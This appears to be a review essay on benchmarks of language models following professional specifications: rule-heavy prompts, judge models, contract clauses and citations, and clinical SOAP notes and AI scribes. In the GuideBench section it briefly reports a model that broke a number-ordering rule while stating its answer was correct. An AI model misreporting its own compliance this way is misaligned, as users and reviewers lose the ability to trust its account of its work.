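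To measure the effect of rule order, the team divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. With few rules, the two rates were about equal. The ratio peaked at 150 to 200 rules, where errors were most concentrated in the later rules. Above 300 rules, it fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models. A specification with a few dozen rules is in the range where order made little difference.

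Other evidence on order is mixed. In *GUIDEBENCH*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the rules in a set of math tasks, and DeepSeek-R1's score did not change. But in *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), moving one sentence within a software specification raised compliance from 19% to 42%, while adding about 1,900 tokens of advice on using the specification lowered it by 2.3 points. An institution can't predict which sentences will be this sensitive to position, but it can test its own important rules in different places.

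### Rules that apply to one part of a document

R2 applies only to the text under "Outcome". A checker that searches the whole note for "Further visit required" would pass a note that has the phrase under "Analysis" and something else under "Outcome". Mao and Chen therefore wrote checkers that find the right part of the answer before testing it. Their 600 prompts range from depth 0, where all rules apply to the whole answer, to depth 3, where a rule may apply to an item in a list inside a section inside a document.

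| All-rules pass rate (%) | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14.7 |

The best of the seven models barely passes 50%. Depth is not the only cause, since the pooled scores imply that deeper prompts also contain more rules. Strict scoring also matters, because when an outer section is missing, every rule inside it counts as failed. Gemini 3 Flash's per-rule rate is only 24.1%, lower than its all-rules rate, because it failed rules this way in prompts with many rules, which count for more in the per-rule rate.

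One of the hardest rule types, which resembles R2, required a value to come from a fixed list. The seven models complied 75.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 complied 82.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 88.2%.

Goldstein and colleagues report much higher scores for rules tied to a section. The models draft a document from an outline, and a rule might require one section to be in German or to use "tournament" at least three times. A second version has no outline, and every rule applies to the whole document. These results, from October 2026, include the newest frontier models in any of the tests here.

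| Model | Average score, rules tied to a section | Average score, rules for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The two sets of results are compatible because Goldstein and colleagues average scores across rules, with a 10% weight for following the outline, whereas Mao and Chen's headline figure counts only documents that pass every rule. With 20 independent rules, an average score of 0.96 would leave only 44% of documents free of errors.

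The right-hand column suggests that models are more likely to break rules like R3 and R4, which cover every line of a note, than R2. I am cautious about that reading because GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, ties with GPT-5.5 in that column. Something other than ability may be lowering the larger models' scores, such as rules that suit a section but are awkward to apply to a whole document.

### Conversations and real system prompts

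Users often add rules as a conversation goes on. In the test by Xu and colleagues, a model reads a conversation of four to ten user turns, with up to three format rules spread across it, and writes the final reply. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule in 48.4% of tasks. Models followed rules from the opening turn as often as rules from the last one, so forgetting did not seem to be the problem within ten turns. The rules themselves were hard to follow, and the models satisfied only 37.5% of them on average.

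Many of these rules, such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text, are stranger than anything a court or hospital would set. A second set of tasks has rules closer to ordinary requests, such as keeping to a role or a topic. On these tasks, the models satisfied 90.6% of rubric items. Each task had 6.8 items on average, however, so the share of tasks in which a model satisfied every item was lower, ranging from 53.0% to 76.5%. Thinking before answering helped with the format rules, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

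System prompts in real applications are longer than most test prompts. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 such applications. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules, and the longest has 15,630 words. The models tested generally did poorly, especially on tool specifications and on complex structures such as conditional rules like R7 and R8. With twelve independent rules, a model must follow each one about 99% of the time to get nine in ten documents fully right.

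### Unfamiliar formats and missing facts

Companies often pass a model's answer straight to another program, which may reject it over one wrong character. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,470 tasks of this kind, including fixed output formats, questions in a set order and sorted tables. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest overall score, 74.0%. The ranking depended heavily on the task. GPT-4.1 came first on output formats with 86.9% but scored 32.5% on sorting.

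Models learn in training to put a final answer inside a "boxed" command with curly brackets. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct did so every time, but when the instruction called for square brackets instead, they complied only 53% and 73% of the time, respectively. A template that closely resembles a common format may therefore be harder for models to follow than its designer expects.

Miao and colleagues also gave models documents retrieved by a search system, which could be irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory. Their 983 tasks come from the operational records of Chinese companies. When the documents did not contain the answer, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in only 42.7% of cases, and one Qwen3 model declined in 6.6%. When documents contradicted each other, the best model pointed this out 44.3% of the time.

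Some of those tasks had no explicit rule about missing or conflicting facts. All 13 models handled conflicts better on tasks with such a rule, but only two handled missing facts clearly better. To follow R7 and write "Not discussed", a model must first recognize that the jottings contain nothing about school, and these results suggest that an explicit rule may not be enough to make it do so.

### GuideBench: rules that change and contradict common sense

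Professional rules change, and a new version may require something that a model would consider wrong. Diao and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem. In one task, a model must decide whether "Sugar-Free Chocolate" and "Zero-Sugar Chocolate" are identical products. The common-sense answer is no, because the ingredients differ. One guideline gives the same answer because "sugar-free" legally allows up to 0.5 grams of sugar per serving. An updated guideline treats the two terms as interchangeable, so the correct answer becomes yes.

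One benchmark starts from instructions in real business tasks. Language models wrote rules for these tasks, each with a condition and an action, and 537 remained after duplicates and implausible rules were removed. Models then edited some of the rules so that the correct answers would change, and human experts corrected the answer key. The benchmark has 1,272 tasks in seven categories. GPT-4o did them twice, once with the rules and once without.

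| Category | Tasks | GPT-4o without guidelines (%) | GPT-4o with guidelines (%) | DeepSeek-R1 with guidelines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price matching | 442 | 74.66 | 84.84 | 80.32 |
| Audit algorithm | 230 | 94.78 | 96.52 | 93.04 |
| Text relevance | 192 | 80.21 | 81.25 | 84.90 |
| Agent chatting | 180 | 95.56 | 100 | 98.89 |
| Hallucination detection | 118 | 94.07 | 94.92 | 96.61 |
| Summarization | 58 | 68.97 | 82.76 | 89.66 |
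| Math | 52 | 7.69 | 13.46 | 65.38 |
| Overall | 1,272 | 80.90 | 86.48 | 87.26 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score of the 18 models, but GPT-4o answered 80.90% of the questions correctly without any guidelines. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how models behave when a rule conflicts with common sense, which is what the benchmark was meant to test.

The math tasks, mostly about shopping coupons, depend more on the rules. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.38% when it wrote out its reasoning and 42.31% when it gave only the answer. Rewriting the rules as equivalent mathematical expressions raised its score to 86.54%, while adding two worked examples made no difference. Of 15 wrong answers the team examined, 13 contained logical errors and two contained misunderstandings of everyday concepts. The model's main difficulty was working out what several rules implied together.

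A model may also break a rule but report following it. In a summarization task, the rules required numbers in ascending order. The model chose a summary that listed 484 plant species before 153 vertebrates and wrote that this order was correct.

These scores overstate how well the models follow format rules. Many models did not follow the required answer format, so the team had GPT-4 tidy up the answers before scoring. Without that step, most models scored below 30%. Such errors matter in professional work; a court office, for example, would not reformat a witness statement for the person filing it. The tasks are also mainly in Chinese, weighted towards online shopping, and require a model to choose or give an answer instead of drafting a document.

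### ComplexConstraints: rules that depend on one another

Surge AI, a data vendor, built the ComplexConstraints benchmark from 75 prompts written by experts such as film producers, restaurant managers and teachers. Judge models grade the answers against 1,559 rubric items, between 15 and 40 per prompt. One prompt describes a film shoot in which four crew members have caught COVID. The model must write a memo to the crew, trace contacts, revise the schedule and write to the bond company. It must also keep the sick people's names out of the memo and follow union rules on rest.

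Some requirements are unstated. For example, the model has to infer that a competent restaurant manager would not assign pork preparation to an employee whose religion forbids pork. Professional specifications have similar gaps, which experienced staff fill without noticing.

Surge AI reports that the top models score under 40%. This score probably counts only responses that satisfy every rule, because a small model with 4 billion parameters satisfied 57.9% of individual items on a similar set. If so, models could score this low while following most rules. With about 21 items per prompt, a model with an independent 95.7% chance of satisfying each item would score about 40%. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it produces training data and uses the same announcement to show that training on such data raises scores.

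### How reliable judge models are

Programs can't check R5 or R6, so most tests of such rules depend on a judge model. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 judges with human verdicts on 6,011 answers. Each judge ranked several answers to the same instruction and was scored on how well its ranking agreed with a reference ranking, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, and humans scored 0.755.

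Judges are better at recognizing a kept rule than a broken one. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 on kept rules and 0.681 on broken ones. On broken rules, GPT-5.1 scored 0.610 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.297. Humans scored 0.923 on kept rules but only 0.744 on broken ones, so some of these verdicts are hard for people too. Judges also did worse on subjective rules about style, on instructions with many rules, and when the answers they judged were better.

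In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 653 rules as kept, partly kept or broken. Because 555 were kept, a judge that always answered "kept" would be right 85% of the time. The judges tested were less reliable on the rarer broken and partly kept rules, even when their overall accuracy was high. More accurate judges did not always give more consistent verdicts when they graded the same answer again. Reasoning improved accuracy but did not always improve consistency.

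Missed violations distort the all-rules rate more than the per-rule rate. Suppose a model follows each rule 95% of the time, and the judge overlooks half of the breaches but raises no false alarms. The measured per-rule rate is 97.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. With eight independent rules, the measured all-rules rate is about 82%, which is 16 points above the true rate of about 66%.

The choice of judge also changes the score. When Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. When Huang and colleagues replaced the judge in their test, only 62.1% of 116 verdicts stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found higher agreement, 88% between their judge and human experts on 150 samples. An institution can use a judge to compare two prompts or two models, but before trusting an absolute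 score, it should have its own staff label a sample of documents that includes many rule violations.

### What these tests leave out

Few of these benchmarks use a specification that a profession enforces. Their rules come from lists of checkable features, from language models or from the prompts of software products. *BMMS* (2026) gives the examples of a bank under MiFID II, the European Union's rules for investment services, and a US broker under the suitability rules of FINRA, the industry's regulator. Each has its own written obligations, and no existing benchmark includes either set in its list of behaviors. Professional writing is the largest family in Huang and colleagues' library of 642 rules, but their main test covers only coding.

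Most scores also count every rule equally. A missed notification under R8 lowers a model's score as much as a stray bullet point under R4, although the missed notification could leave a child in danger and an editor could quickly fix the bullet point. And no one with authority over the documents decides whether a breach is serious enough to reject them. Practice Direction 32 lets a judge admit a defective witness statement, but a pass rate can't show which defects a judge would excuse.

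## Legal drafting: defined terms, clauses and citations

Rewording a contract can change who owes what to whom, so lawyers have conventions for defined terms, verbs and citations that leave little room for a model's default style.

A defined term is a word or phrase that a document gives its own meaning, and it carries only that meaning wherever it appears. Contracts usually capitalize these terms. Pennsylvania Code's *Definitions*, from the state's manual for drafting statutes, recommends defining a word when it has several dictionary meanings and the statute needs an exact one. In a definition, "means" introduces the complete meaning, while "includes" introduces a list that may leave things out. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel (2026), whose attorneys draft bills for the US House of Representatives, lists the use of these two words among its three important conventions.

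Readers of a contract expect one term for one thing, so they may assume that a new word has a new meaning. Ordinary writing advice often encourages varying the words instead. H. W. Fowler, an expert on English usage, coined the phrase "elegant variation" for using synonyms to avoid repetition. *Inelegant Variation*, a guide for legal writers, illustrates it with a soda machine that is later called a "soft-drink dispenser" and then a "carbonated-beverage appliance".

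The verb that creates an obligation depends on whose rules apply. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024) tells the lawyers who write the UK government's bills to avoid "shall", and its examples use "must" instead. It allows an exception for text added to an older Act that already uses "shall". The House Office, by contrast, has a convention for using "shall" and "may". A model that writes in a general legal style can therefore pick the wrong verb for a particular office. It may also add words such as "herewith" and "thereby", which the UK guidance treats as archaic.

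Citations have a fixed form so that readers can find the source. In the United States, most lawyers follow the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages. For example, *Kelo v. City of New London*, 545 U.S. 469 (2005), is the citation for a Supreme Court decision that starts on page 469 of volume 545 of the *United States Reports*.

### How a synonym can change a contract

Here is an invented clause from an agreement to lease office equipment:

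> "Equipment" means the ten printers listed in Schedule 1.
>
> The Customer must insure the Equipment. The Customer must return the Equipment within 14 days after this agreement ends.

A model asked to make this read more smoothly might change the last sentence:

> When this agreement ends, the Customer should return all devices within 14 days.

Suppose the supplier had also given the customer two scanners, which are not in Schedule 1. The customer has no duty to return them under the original clause, but under the new one the supplier can argue that "all devices" covers them, because a drafter who meant only the printers would have repeated "Equipment". The customer can argue that "should" only recommends returning anything. A checker could easily find "should", but to find "devices" it would need a list of every possible synonym for "Equipment".

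No one seems to have published a count of how often models do this to contracts. The risk is plausible, since the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested on student essays changed many words even when asked for minimal edits.

Some models are also poor at finding such slips. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a model to plant flaws in real contracts, including inconsistent use of defined terms, and then asked four models whether each contract contained any discrepancy. For inconsistent terms in commercial contracts, the best accuracy was 50.4%, no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91% of the altered contracts but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 95% of the unaltered ones. A few of those flags may have been correct, because real contracts contain mistakes. All four models are now old or small, so stronger ones may do better.

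### Fluent clauses with legal defects

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) tested four low-cost models on writing contract clauses. Its prompts covered 22 kinds of clause, such as indemnity and confidentiality, and 34 ways a clause can fail. Each combination came in three versions, with one for business-to-business contracts, one for consumer contracts and one for government contracts.

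Judge models scored each clause on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | What the judges assessed |
|---|---|
| Legal soundness | Whether the clause is valid and enforceable |
| Expressiveness | Clarity, precision and freedom from ambiguity |
| Necessity and completeness | Required exceptions, notices, remedies and procedures |
| Scenario alignment | Fit with the parties, the deal and the industry |
| Compliance and regulatory alignment | Privacy, consumer, security and other regulation |
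| Risk allocation | A plausible and defensible split of liability |
| Architectural coherence | No conflict with definitions or other clauses |
| Formal drafting quality | Standard drafting conventions, grammar and terminology |
| Test robustness | Stability when the prompt changes or is adversarial |

Scores ran from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or otherwise severely defective), and the worst of the nine scores became the clause's risk level. This is as strict as an all-rules pass rate. If a clause had an independent 85% chance of scoring 1 on each dimension, it would reach level 1 overall only about 23% of the time.

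Of 8,869 clauses, 23.9% were at level 1 and 16.8% at level 2, which the study calls "generally safe". Another 36.3% were ambiguous or risky (level 3), and 22.9% were problematic or potentially unenforceable (level 4). Only seven clauses reached level 5.

| Model | Level 1 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
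| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

The models did best on formal drafting quality, scenario alignment and architectural coherence, and worst on robustness, regulatory compliance, risk allocation and expressiveness. One clause from GPT-5.4 Nano limited the provider's liability to the fees paid but made no exception for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. Qwen wrote that "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties" and named no governing law, court or arbitration procedure. Consumer contracts were the hardest, with 27.2% of clauses at level 4, compared with 19.3% for government contracts.

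The high score for formal drafting is only mildly encouraging. It combines grammar, terminology and general conventions, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow one firm's house rules. Each prompt was also for a single clause, so there was little surrounding contract text that the clause could conflict with.

The overall failure rates are also rough, because many prompts targeted weaknesses and people reviewed only about 10% of the outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both a judge and a tested model, but it probably gained little from this, since it came last on level 1 clauses. There is little comparable evidence on how frontier models draft clauses.

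Lawyers' edits show how a polished clause can go wrong. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's clause limiting a seller's liability, with an attorney's corrections. The clause began "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary in this Agreement", a stock phrase that makes a provision override everything else. This would have overridden even the exceptions to the limit, such as fraud, listed in the next subsection. The attorney replaced the phrase with "Except as set forth in Section [Number] below".

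The clause also set the limit at the purchase price "paid", but the attorney wanted the limit to include money still owed. If a buyer had paid $20,000 of a $100,000 price when something went wrong, the seller's liability could stop at $20,000. Expert-rated clauses from real contracts avoid this with wording such as "paid or payable".

Other edits concerned convention more than legal effect. The attorney replaced the section number "1" with a placeholder because a liability limit would never be the first section of a contract. The attorney also questioned a closing section on the "basis of the bargain", which is uncommon in commercial contracts and had no clear purpose. This is one example from an unnamed model, so it can't establish how common these errors are. But a model's default style for contracts can be too legalistic as well as too chatty, as when the draft used "notwithstanding",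 which sounds right but reversed which of two provisions was meant to prevail.

Even experts don't always agree on what a good clause looks like. Lawyers usually draft by adapting existing clauses, and *ACORD* is mainly a dataset for finding them. Its annotators disagreed significantly 21% of the time when rating how well clauses matched lawyers' searches.

### When the contract's definition is out of view

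A model can apply a defined term correctly only if it has the definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer if anyone uses the Trademarks without permission. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra whether this duty extends to a similar name that isn't in the exhibit. The model answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it.

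Software often gives a model only the passages that seem relevant to a question. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, those passages included the necessary definition 29% to 44% of the time.

To control what the models already knew, the researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Without definitions, GPT-6 Astra made more errors on common words with new meanings (36.5%) than on invented words (12.7%) or words that kept their usual meanings (4.2%). On a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a word's new meaning, the model followed the definition 99.8% of the time.

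The team also compared several glosses, or short explanations of a term, on 761 questions from the invented vocabularies.

| What DeepSeek V4 Flash had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No definition | 69.9% |
| The source's own definition | 96.6% |
| A gloss that a model wrote from the source | 94.9% |
| A gloss that DeepSeek wrote without the source | 70.8% |

Asking a model to explain its terms before it starts corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong, so it is no substitute for supplying the definitions. Asking the same question several times doesn't help much either. DeepSeek made 229 errors without a definition, and in 93 of those cases it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

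Results on real contracts were less consistent. Supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 wrong answers but made 83 right ones wrong. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 90.3% with a model's paraphrase of the definition and to 98.2% with the contract's exact words. A paraphrase may lose something that matters in a contract, even though it works nearly as well as the original definition for invented vocabulary.

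Faulty questions may explain part of the difference between the two contract tests. Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys. When one of the researchers checked nine contract questions, six were invalid or unanswerable from the source, though the sample was weighted toward questions on which earlier checks had disagreed. GPT-6 Astra did not take the contract tests, and all these tasks involve reading rather than drafting. Still, a model has to read clause 9 before revising it, and it will make the same mistake if the definitions in clause 1 are missing from its input.

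### Official terms in Hong Kong judgments

Translation makes the conflict between everyday and legal meanings especially visible. "Consideration" means careful thought in everyday English, but in contract law it means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Hong Kong's official languages are English and Chinese, and its Department of Justice publishes glossaries with official Chinese translations of legal terms.

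*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) describes a system that translates judgments of Hong Kong's highest court. One model looks up the legal terms in the official glossary. Another translates each sentence and must use the official translations word for word. Four more review the result for meaning, terminology, citation format and judicial style. The instructions give "consideration" as an example of a word with two meanings, but the study reports no separate result for it.

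Removing the glossary lowered an automatic translation-quality score by 4.6 to 4.8 points out of 100 in the three models tested without it. Removing the citation reviewer lowered the score by about 2 points, and removing the style reviewer by less than 1. The score measures overall quality, so it doesn't show how many terms the glossary corrected. But the size of the glossary drop is consistent with Wu and Xiao's finding that a model's own knowledge of a term is a poor substitute for an authoritative source.

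Ten certified legal translators also compared the official human translation of one judgment with translations by GPT-4o and the full system. They rated the system's version highest for accuracy of legal meaning and the human version highest for coherence and style. The study used GPT-4o and older or smaller models, so the gains could be smaller with models that know more Hong Kong law.

### Citation format

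Citations provide the best evidence on recent models. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2025) opens with a lawyer who gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source and asked it to format the citation. The chatbot returned the wrong title and authors, and the lawyer filed the result in court.

The 2026 version of the study tests six models on 914 full citations from legal writing textbooks and the *Harvard Law Review*. The prompts contain all the necessary facts, so the models only have to arrange them. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expert's version, including italics and small capitals, except for trivial details such as the shape of quotation marks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 51.3%, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest at 22.7%, and the average was 42.6%.

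The models did better on familiar forms, getting 71.5% of shortened case citations right but only 18.1% of citations to court filings and 6.6% of citations to electronic statutes. They also did much better on citations for practitioners' documents (57.7%) than on those for academic articles (27.5%), partly because the academic style requires more special typefaces. With thinking on, GPT-5.6 Sol got 25.3% of the academic citations right, but 64.5% if typeface didn't count.

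Some citation errors are more serious than a missing italic comma, which a court would probably forgive. One model shortened "reversed on other grounds" to "reversed", which wrongly suggests that a higher court rejected the point a lawyer might cite the case for. Another model invented a volume and page number for an unpublished decision.

Putting the relevant *Bluebook* rules in the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score from 42.2% to 63.1%. With the rules, it scored 79.2% on practitioners' citations alone. At that rate, a brief with 20 such citations would have about a 1% chance of containing no citation errors, if errors were independent. Letting the model think without giving it the rules raised the overall score less, to 47.5%.

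Dahl and Martínez got better results by having each model extract the facts, such as the parties, court and year, and then having ordinary software format the citation. The average score for the six models rose to 75.0%, and the best score was 85.5%. Given the correct facts, the software formatted 98.2% of 228 new citations correctly, so most of the remaining errors came from the models misreading the source information.

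The study also entered a model in the *Bluebook* exams that five law reviews use to select student editors, using OpenAI's o3 for four exams and GPT-5 for the other. At four of the five schools, the model scored below every successful candidate. At one school, it ranked 131st of 291 applicants, ahead of more than half of them, but only the top 58 were selected. At another, it came last of 119.

These results apply only to the *Bluebook*. OSCOLA, the citation standard common in British law schools, is much shorter, so it might be easier for models to follow.

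### Court filing rules

Dahl and Martínez note that little is known about whether models can follow local court rules and judges' standing orders, fill in legal templates or cross-reference terms between documents. There seems to be just as little evidence on whether models can follow legislative drafting manuals.

Researchers sometimes leave formal rules out of their tests because they are hard to score. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in the Supreme Court of India. It excluded the drafting paper, in which the case title, list of parties, affidavits, signatures and margins must match the court's templates. In a pilot, a qualified advocate had graded one generated draft and marked it "not evaluable" because of formal defects, including wrong rule numbers and an incorrect statement about court fees.

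A single draft is weak evidence for the study's claim that models frequently violate such requirements. Some of these requirements, such as margins and page numbers, also depend more on word-processing software than on the model. But the excluded paper was the part of the exam closest to a binding specification.

*PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, includes drafting rules in its tasks. Its prompt for a bill of complaint requires the template for that type of case and a length of 2,500 to 3,000 characters, and it forbids conversational filler such as "Certainly, here is your document".

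## Clinical notes: fixed sections, terse style and nothing added

Clinical notes have fixed sections and technical terms, as contracts do. Unlike contracts, they also must not give a result for anything that nobody asked about or examined. Models that have learned to give complete answers often break this rule.

### What belongs in each section

Many doctors record a visit as a SOAP note, named after its four sections. "Subjective" contains what the patient reports, such as symptoms and history. "Objective" contains what the clinician observed or measured, including examination findings and test results. "Assessment" gives the diagnosis or working diagnosis, and "Plan" lists treatment, referrals and follow-up. The format is binding when a clinic or hospital requires it.

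A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, it should include test results, diagnoses, management and follow-up. The writer has to find these in an electronic record that is about 80% free text.

Radiology reports usually have four parts, which *RadCoT* lists as clinical information, technique, findings and impression. The findings describe what is on the image, and the impression gives the probable interpretation. Reports must also be unambiguous about measurements and the side of the body.

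Clinicians write tersely because their colleagues read notes in a hurry, and a long note makes important facts harder to find. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the median length was 5 words for the radiologists' reports and 275 for those by MedGemma, an open medical model from Google. The tersest model had a median of 10.

Here is an invented example of a SOAP note. A woman phones her doctor about a cough that started five days ago. The doctor asks about fever, and she says she has had none. The doctor thinks the cough is probably viral and asks her to call again if it lasts more than three weeks.

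> **S:** Cough for 5 days. Denies fever.
>
> **O:** No information provided.
>
> **A:** Probable viral cough.
>
> **P:** Call again if cough lasts more than 3 weeks.

A model might write "Lungs clear, no acute distress" under O because notes about coughs often contain such a line, even though nobody listened to the patient's lungs. A checker would probably pass the false line, and if another doctor heard crackles a week later, the record would wrongly suggest that they were new.

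The same applies to symptoms that a patient doesn't have. "Denies fever" belongs in the note because the doctor asked about fever, but "denies chest pain" would be false because chest pain never came up. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* gives an example from an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. A clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with this translation into psychiatric terms. If nobody had asked, the same phrase would have recorded an assessment that never happened.

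### How models fill gaps

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a GPT model summarized notes that had some words blacked out. Reviewers found that the model filled in the missing words in 15 cases, once with "headache". It also invented follow-up appointments in 11 cases and advice on when to return to the emergency department in 7. Emergency notes often contain such details, so the model probably supplied what usually comes next.

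In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four standard primary care visits to six AI scribes. Three put information in the wrong SOAP section, for example under "Objective" when there had been no physical examination. Some of this information may have been the patient's own account, but a reader would take it for something the clinician had observed.

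Completely invented procedures seem rarer. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which one of 50 AI-assisted notes described procedures that never took place.

Some developers have decided that instructions are not enough to stop a model from making things up. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for Taiwanese hospitals whose model sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team told the model not to introduce new values and had nurses confirm every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so it stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display them directly from the record.

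In a study by Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were hallucinated, with no basis in the source. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucinated sentence.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to check 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits. The physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts. In 5.3%, they found some kind of error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

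Officially approved scribes can still make such errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators had found inaccuracies in the notes of most of the scribes the province approved. Nine of the 20 systems invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026).

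Omissions are more common than inventions. Taylor's physicians found them in 18% of drafts, and Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45%. In a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro by Grolleau and colleagues, 25 of 100 summaries had omissions and two had hallucinations. A stricter ban on additions could cause more omissions if it led a model to leave out anything doubtful, so a hospital that tightens its prompt should count both omissions and inventions.

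### Frontier models and an exact-header prompt

The prompt in Faisal's *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) tells the model to use only what the dialogue states, and not to guess or "add normal exam findings". The note must have four headers, "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:", in that order and once each, with no introduction, bullets or extra headings. The prompt explains what belongs in each section and requires "No information provided" where the dialogue has nothing relevant.

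Faisal gave this prompt to GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. The test set had 326 conversations between patients and clinicians. Of these, 250 were synthetic conversations from the OMI Health dataset, 66 were role-played visits from ACI-Bench, and 10 were mock primary care consultations from PriMock57.

Each model wrote every note under four conditions, with its built-in reasoning on or off and with or without an example. A search program retrieved the example, one conversation and its note, from the same dataset to guide style and organization.

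The main score averages seven measures of similarity to a reference note. Five mainly count shared words or letter sequences, and two use small language models to compare meaning. A perfect match would score 1.

| Model | No reasoning, no example | No reasoning, example | Reasoning, no example | Reasoning, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.454 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
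| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.506 |

Reasoning substantially lowered only GPT-5.4's score, which fell by 0.061 without an example, compared with 0.006 for DeepSeek and 0.004 for Gemma. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B, also rated the notes for clinical correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an example, reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's rating from 4.10 to 3.28 with the first judge and from 4.70 to 3.62 with the second. The second judge rated DeepSeek's and Gemma's notes slightly higher with reasoning.

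The main score gives each dataset equal weight, so the 10 PriMock57 consultations count as much as the 250 synthetic conversations. GPT-5.4 lost the most on PriMock57. If every conversation counted equally, its loss would be about 0.04, which is smaller but still clear.

Faisal suggests that a good SOAP note condenses what was said and keeps to the format, and that open-ended deliberation doesn't help with either. This explanation is plausible, and Faisal cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 86.3% of 95 models did worse on clinical text when they reasoned step by step. But it doesn't account for why the other two models lost so little, or why thinking helped with the format rules in Inverse IFEval.

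Another possible explanation is that, with reasoning on, GPT-5.4 reached a length limit and cut some notes short. Reasoning greatly increased the number of tokens it used. It also made the confidence interval around its score about four times as wide, which suggests that some notes were very poor, not that all were slightly worse. If so, a higher limit would solve the problem. The judges had to list the invented claims and missing facts in each note, and counting these would help to decide between the explanations, but the study reports only overall scores.

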